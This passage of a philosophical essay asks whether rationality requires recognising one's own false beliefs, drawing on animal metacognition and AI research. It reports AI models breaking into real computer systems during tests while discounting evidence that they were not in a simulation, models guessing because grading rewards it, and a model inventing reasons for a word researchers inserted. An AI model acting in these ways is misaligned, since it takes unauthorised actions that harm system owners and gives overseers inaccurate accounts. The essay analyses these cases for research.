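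In 2013 Lucie Charles and colleagues hid the stimulus instead of relying on people to overlook their errors. They flashed a digit, followed by a mask that often kept people from seeing it, and asked whether the digit was larger or smaller than five. People then reported whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought their answer was wrong. The early wave occurred only when they had seen the digit. But even when they had not seen the digit, they were better than chance at judging whether they had made a mistake. The researchers suggested that the brain has two ways of evaluating an answer, a conscious one that compares it with the right answer and an unconscious one that estimates how likely it is to be correct. Dehaene (2026), who worked on the study, still lists error detection among the things the brain can do unconsciously.

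Awareness of an error can also occur without the early wave. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (2025), Dumsky, Maier and colleagues asked people to respond to a target and ignore the distracting symbols around it. On some trials people could not see the target, but they could still detect certain errors. Someone who knew that the distracting symbols never matched the target could tell that she had pressed a wrong key if she responded to them, even without knowing which key was right. Awareness of these errors was accompanied by the later wave but not the early one.

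The early wave is therefore a poor candidate for the thought "I was wrong". It probably registers a mismatch between what someone did and what the task required, and a brain can register that without representing any belief. The students' mistakes were also slips of the eye, since they knew that they should look away from the target. When they had a false belief, it was that they had succeeded in doing so, and they failed to recognise that belief as false. Even a signal of conflict between two beliefs might not amount to a thought about oneself. As Rosenthal observes, a state can register that two contents conflict without representing that the person is in a state with either content.

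Charles's experiment is closer to what premise 3 is about, because people did judge whether they were wrong, and their judgements were better than guesses. But those judgements were presumably conscious, even though people were unaware of the digit on which they partly depended. Someone might similarly have a conscious hunch that she has misspelled a word without knowing what prompted it.

These experiments do not refute premise 3, because none of them shows that anyone has unconsciously thought "my belief was false". They do show that people can correct errors without consciously recognising them. This is a bigger problem for premise 1, since a creature that corrected its mistakes this way might have little need to recognise them. A defender of premise 1 can reply that the students slowed down only after errors they had noticed, so adjusting one's general approach after a mistake may require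 awareness. However, whatever made the students notice an error may also have made them slow down.

### Whether metacognition is conscious by definition

If judging oneself wrong has to be conscious, an animal that monitored its own judgements would show that it was conscious. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, thinks metacognition is conscious by definition. He reasons that thinking about one's own thoughts is thinking about oneself, and he cannot see how anyone could do this without being conscious of it. He adds that nobody engages in metacognition while asleep or under a general anaesthetic.

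The point about anaesthetics depends on confusing two kinds of consciousness. Rosenthal (2025), in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, distinguishes a creature's being conscious, which means roughly that it is awake and responsive, from a mental state's being conscious. A person who is wide awake still has many unconscious thoughts. People do not monitor their own thinking under an anaesthetic, but this shows at most that a creature has to be awake to do so.

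Asher Koriat, Nate Kornell and Nicholas Shea are among those who separate metacognition from consciousness. Many researchers now distinguish explicit metacognition, which is conscious, from implicit metacognition, which is not. They reason that unconscious processes support every conscious one. For example, nobody can observe the mechanism that brings a telephone number to mind, but it is still part of remembering the number. Comstock would prefer to call the implicit kind "cognition". This is partly a choice of words, but if metacognition is conscious by definition, nobody can establish that a monkey has it without first establishing that the monkey is conscious of its own thoughts. The monkey's behaviour in the tests would then not help to decide whether it is conscious of them.

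The same disagreement arises over Carruthers's explanation of why animals hesitate between almost equally attractive options. Justin Couchman and colleagues replied that the mechanism behind this hesitation is itself metacognition, since it assesses the results of first-order thinking and changes the animal's strategy. Comstock sides with Carruthers and likens the mechanism to the metal strip in a thermostat, because it only compares the strength of two beliefs.

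Gennaro infers consciousness from behaviour more readily. People who decline a difficult question are aware of being uncertain, so when a dolphin declines the same kind of question in the same pattern, Gennaro thinks the simplest explanation is that the dolphin is aware of its uncertainty too. Comstock is more cautious, because people often invent explanations for their behaviour afterwards and may think about their own thoughts less often than they suppose.

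He therefore proposes to begin with people trained to report such thoughts accurately and to record when they occur. Researchers would then look for what accompanies these reports in the body, the brain, the genes and particular cell types, and in a mathematical measure of how the brain integrates information. If an animal acted as if it were thinking about its thoughts and also matched this human profile, it would probably be thinking about them consciously.

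People can report only conscious thoughts, so a profile that Comstock built from their reports would also include features that unconscious metacognition shares, such as effort or a faster heartbeat. To find out what is special about the conscious kind, researchers would also need examples of people monitoring themselves without awareness. The experiments on unnoticed errors help because they compare the two in the same people. On current evidence, the later brain wave would be a better guide than the early one, though it too may reflect something that merely accompanies awareness.

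### Conscious perceptions and unconscious thoughts

Dennett held that researchers should first develop a theory of human consciousness and then see which animals it applies to. He concluded from his own theory that animals are probably never in conscious mental states, and he doubted that a creature without language could have thoughts about its own mind. Rosenthal agrees with Dennett's method but not his conclusion.

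They agree that intelligent behaviour does not show that an animal's mental states are conscious. In the 1960s, researchers removed the main visual area from the brain of a monkey called Helen. She gradually learned to walk around obstacles again, pick up tiny objects and even catch flies. People with the same kind of damage say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field, so Rosenthal concludes that all of Helen's vision was unconscious.

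To find out which of an animal's perceptions are conscious, Rosenthal recommends looking for criteria for unconscious perception that its perceptions sometimes fail to meet. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig trained three macaques with damage on one side of the brain to touch the place where a light had appeared, or a separate area if there had been no light. When the light was on their blind side, they touched the "no light" area if it was available, but otherwise they often touched the right place, as people with blindsight do when they guess. They never used the "no light" area for lights on their good side, and Rosenthal infers that they saw those lights consciously. But a monkey might report "no light" whenever a visual signal is very weak, whether or not any of its vision is conscious. Rosenthal himself remarks that unconscious perceptions usually have weaker signals than conscious ones.

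Rosenthal also has a theoretical reason to think that many animals have conscious perceptions. A young animal has to learn which sights go with which sounds, as an infant learns that its mother's face goes with her voice. Rosenthal thinks it can represent such a connection only by having thoughts about its own sensations, which are higher-order thoughts. An obvious objection is that the infant needs only to connect a face with a voice, both of which are in the world. He replies that infants have no access to faces and voices apart from the sensations they produce. But it does not follow that infants must think about those sensations. An infant might learn about its mother through them, just as people see a garden through a window without thinking about the glass.

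Rosenthal treats thoughts differently from perceptions. He thinks monkeys and apes can monitor their own thinking to some extent, and takes this as evidence that they can have some higher-order thoughts. But he does not think this monitoring makes their beliefs conscious, because he doubts that they can think of themselves as having particular thoughts. Children learn to do that through talking, as they hear adults say what people think and discover that when they are inclined to say something, they can also say that they think it. On this view, an animal's thoughts can be perfectly rational even if none of them is conscious, so rationality does not require reflective consciousness.

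In his 2008 article, Rosenthal imagines how creatures that could already talk might first have acquired conscious thoughts. They begin to explain one another's words and actions by supposing that inner thoughts cause them. They then infer their own beliefs in the same way, from what they themselves say and do. At this stage neither their beliefs nor their inferences are conscious. Their beliefs become conscious only when the inferences have become automatic and the creatures seem to know their own beliefs directly.

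Suppose one of these creatures, at the earlier stage, walks to a food store and finds it empty. It infers from having walked there that it believed there was food inside, and it judges that this belief was false. It would then have the kind of thought that premise 2 requires, without being conscious of having it. Rosenthal's history is speculative, and perhaps no creature has ever been at this stage. But a defender of premise 3 would still have to explain why such a creature is impossible. Pointing out that people are usually conscious of their mistakes when they recognise them would not be enough.

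## Whether AI systems recognise their own mistakes

Rosenthal's imaginary creature works out from its own behaviour that it had a false belief. A language model can do something similar when it rereads an answer it has just given and writes "I was wrong". A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text, and it answers questions by making these predictions one after another. A reasoning model writes out a series of steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one.

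When a model writes "I was wrong", that is weak evidence that it has recognised a mistake, because people have written those words many times in the texts that models learn from. The way models learn is also weak evidence. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the words that actually come next and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The model learns from prediction errors, as the monkeys did when they came to expect juice, and this requires no thought about a belief. Better evidence comes from how trained models deal with errors while they work.

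### Checking a sum

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes 398. It then works out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, adds them and changes its answer to 408.

AI models could not reliably recognise their own mistakes in 2023. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers without any hint about whether the answers were right. The models corrected some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones, so reviewing did not improve their overall accuracy. Earlier experiments had looked more promising, partly because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

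Developers have since trained reasoning models by rewarding them for correct final answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, reports that these models often criticise and revise their own steps, which helps them reach the right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Such work would be very difficult without error correction. If each step of a 300-step argument has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If the model also catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, each step is right 99.9% of the time, and the chance that every step is right rises to about 74%.

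When a model writes that it is checking its work, the check is not always useful. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that passages of reflection often barely change a model's confidence, and that reflecting can cause small models to make new errors. A model may write "let me check that" because such phrases are common in careful reasoning, and then repeat what it wrote before.

Even successful checking does not have to involve a thought about a belief. The line "17 × 24 = 398" is in the text in front of the model, so the model can judge it false just as it could a line in a student's homework. This would be metarepresentation of a public representation, as when the traveller decides that her map is out of date. When the model writes "I was wrong", it may be registering only that the line is false and that it appears in the model's own answer.

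### Answering without knowing

Language models often give confident answers to questions they cannot answer correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation as an example. ChatGPT and DeepSeek each gave a plausible but incorrect title.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate", as the firm defined it for Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest*, is how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have declined or admitted that it did not know. The firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If each model failed to answer 400 questions correctly, Gemini 4 Argon would have given wrong answers to 16 of them and GPT-6.2 Astra to 236,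 and each would have declined the rest.

This difference has little to do with how many facts the models get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 gets more facts right than GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any model tested at the time, yet it made up answers to 91% of the questions it could not answer correctly. This rate can also change quickly between models from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. That 51% is not directly comparable with the later 59%, because Artificial Analysis revised its questions in October.

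A model may guess because guessing has raised its score. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing yields an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so declining is better. Artificial Analysis warns that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. A high rate of wrong answers may therefore reflect a policy of guessing more than an inability to detect uncertainty.

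A low rate does not prove that a model monitors its own knowledge, because a program that declined every question would score 0%. Hampton's comparison between chosen and forced memory tests would be more informative. It is easier to make with models than with monkeys, because researchers can ask a model the same question twice, once with the option of declining and once without. A model that does much better on the questions it chooses to answer has some way of telling which ones it will get right. But it might just have learned that questions about obscure people are difficult, as Smith's dolphin might have learned which tones were difficult.

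Models often have more information about their uncertainty than their stated confidence reveals. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, or look at the probabilities it gives to possible next words. They then calculate a ratio that is 1 if the confidence uses all the information behind the model's answers and lower if some is lost. Liu and colleagues report ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence based on probabilities, although these figures come from different studies of different models. On a scale from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the stated ratings fell on just three numbers.

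A model can decline to answer because its probabilities are spread over several possible answers, without any thought about its own reliability. Such probabilities are much like the weak beliefs that Carruthers attributes to rats. Liu and colleagues also report that models struggle to adjust their confidence after doing badly on a task, though people in the same study could. A person who has got half the questions in a quiz wrong has a reason to distrust her next answer, even if it seems obvious. A model that doesn't adjust its confidence to its record lacks something like the historian's thought that some of her present beliefs are probably false.

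### Evidence against the instructions

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal their actions.

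That was overriding evidence against the claim that the systems were simulated. It was also undermining evidence about the instructions, which had proved unreliable on an important point, like the stranger who gave the visitor directions to the post office. The models seem to have responded poorly to both kinds of evidence.

These incidents do not show that the models were incapable of responding well. An office worker whose manager has announced a fire drill may dismiss the first smell of smoke, even though she knows that managers can be mistaken. The models may also have given too much weight to finishing the task. A more revealing test would be to see what a model does after it discovers that one claim in its instructions is false. If it then checked unrelated claims from the same source, it would be treating the source itself as unreliable, as Sam's colleague does when Sam promises to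 bring a cake.

Debates between models test how they respond to disagreement. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models estimated their chances of winning a debate that only one side could win. The models started out overconfident, became more certain as the debate went on, and could end up with estimates that could not both be right. For example, if each side is 75% sure of winning, the two probabilities add up to 150%. Like Christensen's friends at the restaurant, the debaters should have become less confident.

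### A user's false belief

Suppose a user writes that she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, then asks whether she believes this. The correct answer is yes, although the capital is Canberra. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study in which Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs to 24 models. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. But when the belief belonged to a third person, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

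This makes it unlikely that the newer models had no way to represent false beliefs. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) looked for another explanation by retesting the first-person questions on ten models with publicly available weights, using 500 true and 500 false statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false statements than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models did better on false statements.

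Nguyen and Salim suspected that the models were checking whether the statement was true instead of whether the user believed it. When a model checked the facts in its written reasoning, it answered correctly for 25.1% of false statements, compared with 75.8% when it did not. They then told the models either to check the facts or not to. The table shows how often the models correctly acknowledged that the user believed a false statement.

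| How the user expressed the belief | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |

Adding one sentence of instruction removed most of the errors, so the models had the ability but did not use it. Their errors were like those of a person too eager to correct others to listen to the question. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

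However, a model can pass this test by repeating what the user has just written, without understanding that beliefs can be false. Inferring a belief that nobody has stated is harder. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes stories in which two characters each paint an object a different colour and an observer sees only one of them do it. The model has to infer what colour the observer thinks the object is. In a related story, the text gave both a believed colour and the true one, and when a question did not specify which was wanted, the model gave the true one. Models seem to default to what is true, like the children who said they had expected pencils in the sweet box.

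*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier models did poorly on false-belief stories when researchers made small changes to them, which suggests that the models relied partly on familiar wording. More recent models do better on more complicated problems. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could act to cause particular beliefs in others. Older models did worse when the intended belief was about another belief rather than about the world, but newer models did not appear to.

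These experiments support the view that models can keep track of false beliefs, at least in stories and simple situations, but they all concern other people's beliefs. On Carruthers's account, a mind that can attribute false beliefs to others needs only to apply the same ability to itself to recognise its own. A model's earlier answers give it plenty of material to interpret, so it could recognise its own mistakes much as it recognises Mary's.

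### A concept planted in the network

Introspection would give a model access to something that its words do not reveal. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to test for it. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a pattern for the concept *bread*, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

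Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the right strength and about two thirds of the way through the network's layers. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not inferring the concept from its own words. The injected patterns did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards saying yes does not explain the result.

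This ability was fragile. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports similar results, with moderate success and no false alarms. They think the ability comes mainly from the later training that turns a network into an assistant, rather than from the initial training on text.

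Lindsey counts a model as introspectively aware only if it represents its own state, and he compares this representation to a higher-order thought. A model with a strong impulse to write "love" might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without recognising anything about itself. Asking whether it has noticed an injected thought is a better test, because an impulse to write "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". But Lindsey acknowledges that he did not show directly that the models represented their own states.

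Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that convincing evidence of introspection must show that a model uses information about its internal states that is not available from the input, and that it represents those states instead of merely being affected by them. They re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. In one of these, the labels depended largely on whether a sentence described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues removed this connection, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

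Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, since nothing in the text reveals the planted concept. Singh and colleagues asked whether the models had detected an injection or just something odd. They added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was somehow related to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, as Claude had, but they often classified the strange prompts as injections too. They still could not reliably distinguish these prompts from injections when given the option of saying that the text had been manipulated.

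This is a strong objection to the claim that models know when somebody has altered their activations, though it may not apply to Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test in this way. It is a weaker objection to introspection in general. Someone with a tune in her head may know which tune it is without knowing whether she heard it in a shop or remembered it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, but they make the more basic point that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large. The rule would respond to the right condition without having a thought about it, as a thermostat does.

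In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model came closer to recognising a mistake. He asked it for the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that it was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for *bread* before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect.

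The model's verdict therefore depended partly on activity in the network before the word appeared. This is like noticing a slip of the tongue, when a person recognises that she did not say what she had meant to say. The verdict took more than rereading the text, but the model could disown the word without having any concept of a false belief. The made-up reasons also suggest caution about the model's explanations, as Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers does about people's.

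### Predicting one's own answers

A model with access to its own workings should also be able to predict its own behaviour better than other models can. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this with four tasks in *Me, Myself, and π*. For example, a model had to predict the fifth word of its answer without first writing the answer, or work out which of five versions of a question had led to one of its responses. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

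Models that did well at one task did not always do well at the others. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at predicting words and choices, but it scored 42% at identifying the original question, compared with 61% for Grok 4.1 Fast. This suggests the tasks rely on several separate skills rather than a general ability to introspect.

A model can predict its own words without thinking about itself. A person can predict how she would finish a rhyme by finishing it in her head. Nobody else can predict her answer this way, but she only has to think about the rhyme. A model may likewise predict the fifth word of its answer by starting to compute that answer.

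Naphade and colleagues' task about moral dilemmas partly rules this out. A model had to predict immediately what it would choose after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas were, so it was not just reporting its first reaction. But being asked for a prediction may have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers found that such requests made another model spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest led to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the better predictions may have come from thinking about the dilemma rather than about the model's own mind.

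Liu and colleagues find similarly mixed results across the field and conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. Models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but these predictions do not improve as they become familiar with it. DeepSeek-R1 could not tell how long its own reasoning was. GPT-5 could explain about as well as people can how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, but the older GPT-4o could not. Several of the negative results come from models that have since been replaced, so those results are poor evidence about the best current systems.

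### What a machine would need in order to think

All these tests assume that a model's words mean something to it. In his essay *Turing's Test*, Davidson asked how anyone could establish this. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Davidson thought that the messages alone could not show whether the machine meant anything by its words. The interrogator would also need to observe how those words were connected with objects and events in a world they shared. He accepted that a machine might have thoughts about the world, but only if it had a suitable history of interacting with it.

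Malcolm's dog interacted with trees but, in Davidson's view, had no network of beliefs about them. A language model is almost the reverse, since it can produce many true sentences about trees, their roots and their leaves but may never have interacted with a tree. Davidson could therefore compare the model's words to the heat-seeking missile's apparent desires, and hold that their meaning belongs to the people who wrote the texts it learned from.

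The comparison is imperfect because the missile's designers chose its target, whereas nobody chose most of what a language model will write. The texts the model learned from are also connected with the world, since people wrote many of them after looking at trees. Similarly, someone who has never been to Peru can have beliefs about it from books. Davidson could answer that she understands the books only because she learned many of their words by dealing with things around her, with other people's help.

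Some machines now interact with both objects and people. Artificial Analysis tests how well language models can understand, plan and act in the physical world, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score. Suppose a robot controlled by such a model reports that a mug is empty, a person points out that there is coffee in it, and the robot looks again and corrects itself. The robot and the person are responding to the same mug and to each other, which is what Davidson's triangulation requires. He might still want to know whether the robot learned any of its words in this way, but that depends on how engineers built and trained it, and the answer could differ between machines.

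### Indicators of consciousness

A machine could have thoughts without being conscious of them. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed judging AI systems by a list of indicators, which are design features that scientific theories connect with consciousness. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Their indicators from higher-order theories include monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise, and a strong tendency to update beliefs in line with the results. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

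The evidence on confidence suggests that language models partly meet the monitoring requirement, although they mostly monitor things other than perception. It gives less support to the idea that they act on the results. Liu and colleagues report that models often fail to adjust their behaviour even when their networks contain information about whether they are likely to succeed.

These indicators concern whether a system is conscious of anything at all, such as a colour or a sound, not whether it is reflectively conscious. A system could satisfy every indicator and never consider whether one of its beliefs was false. A model that finds its mistake by rereading its answer relies on inference, so on Rosenthal's theory it would be like his imaginary creature before its beliefs became conscious. Lindsey's experiments are more relevant because the models could not have found the injected concepts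 by reading their own words.

### An error in a long proof

Suppose that a system writes a 300-step proof and finds that step 212 does not follow. It traces the error to step 40, where it divided by a number without considering that it might be zero. It deals with zero as a separate case, then checks every later step that relied on the division. This system might be a counterexample to the argument that rationality requires reflective consciousness, or it might be the kind of reflective thinker that the argument describes.

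The system is arguably a counterexample because everything it does can concern numbers and written steps. An ordinary proof checker, a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, can find the fault in step 212, and few people would credit it with thoughts about its beliefs. The system can also repair the fault without thinking "I believed that the number was not zero", in the same way that it could repair a stranger's proof. Yet it is hard to think of a clearer example of responding to reasons. A proof sets out the reasons for each claim, and the system gives up or repairs a claim when it finds that the reasons do not support it. If that is enough for rationality, a creature can be rational without being able to think "my belief was false", and premise 1 is false. If finding the fault in step 212 already counts as recognising a mistake, premise 2 is false instead.

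Supporters of the other answer can point out that the system did more than replace a faulty line. The proof never stated that the number was not zero, so the system had to work out that it had assumed this. It also had to distinguish evidence that a claim is false (overriding evidence) from evidence that its argument for the claim is bad (undermining evidence). It then looked for other conclusions that depended on the same oversight. Rolls argues that people have thoughts about their thoughts because these help them make corrections of this kind. The system also has sentences in which it can hold a thought and examine it, which Bermúdez thinks animals lack. If Carruthers is right that people learn what they believe partly by interpreting their inner speech, it seems unfair to disqualify a machine for interpreting its written steps.

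Davidson might reject both answers if the system had only ever dealt with text. On his view, it would have no beliefs about numbers or anything else, and would be neither rational nor mistaken. People would find its proofs useful in the way a calculator is useful. This position is consistent, but it becomes harder to accept as such systems produce new mathematics.

A successful repair fits either of the first two answers, so it would help to test whether the system treats its own errors as evidence about itself. Researchers could mix its steps with another system's. Suppose it finds that it overlooked the case of zero in three of its own steps. If it then rechecks its remaining steps for the same oversight, but not the other system's, it is drawing a conclusion about its own reasoning, as Aisha does when she distrusts her calculation at high altitude. If it rechecks every step equally, or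 only the three it found, it may be thinking only about the proof. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that some models can distinguish their own words from words someone else inserted. But the evidence that models learn little from their own poor performance gives some reason to expect that many of them would fail this test.
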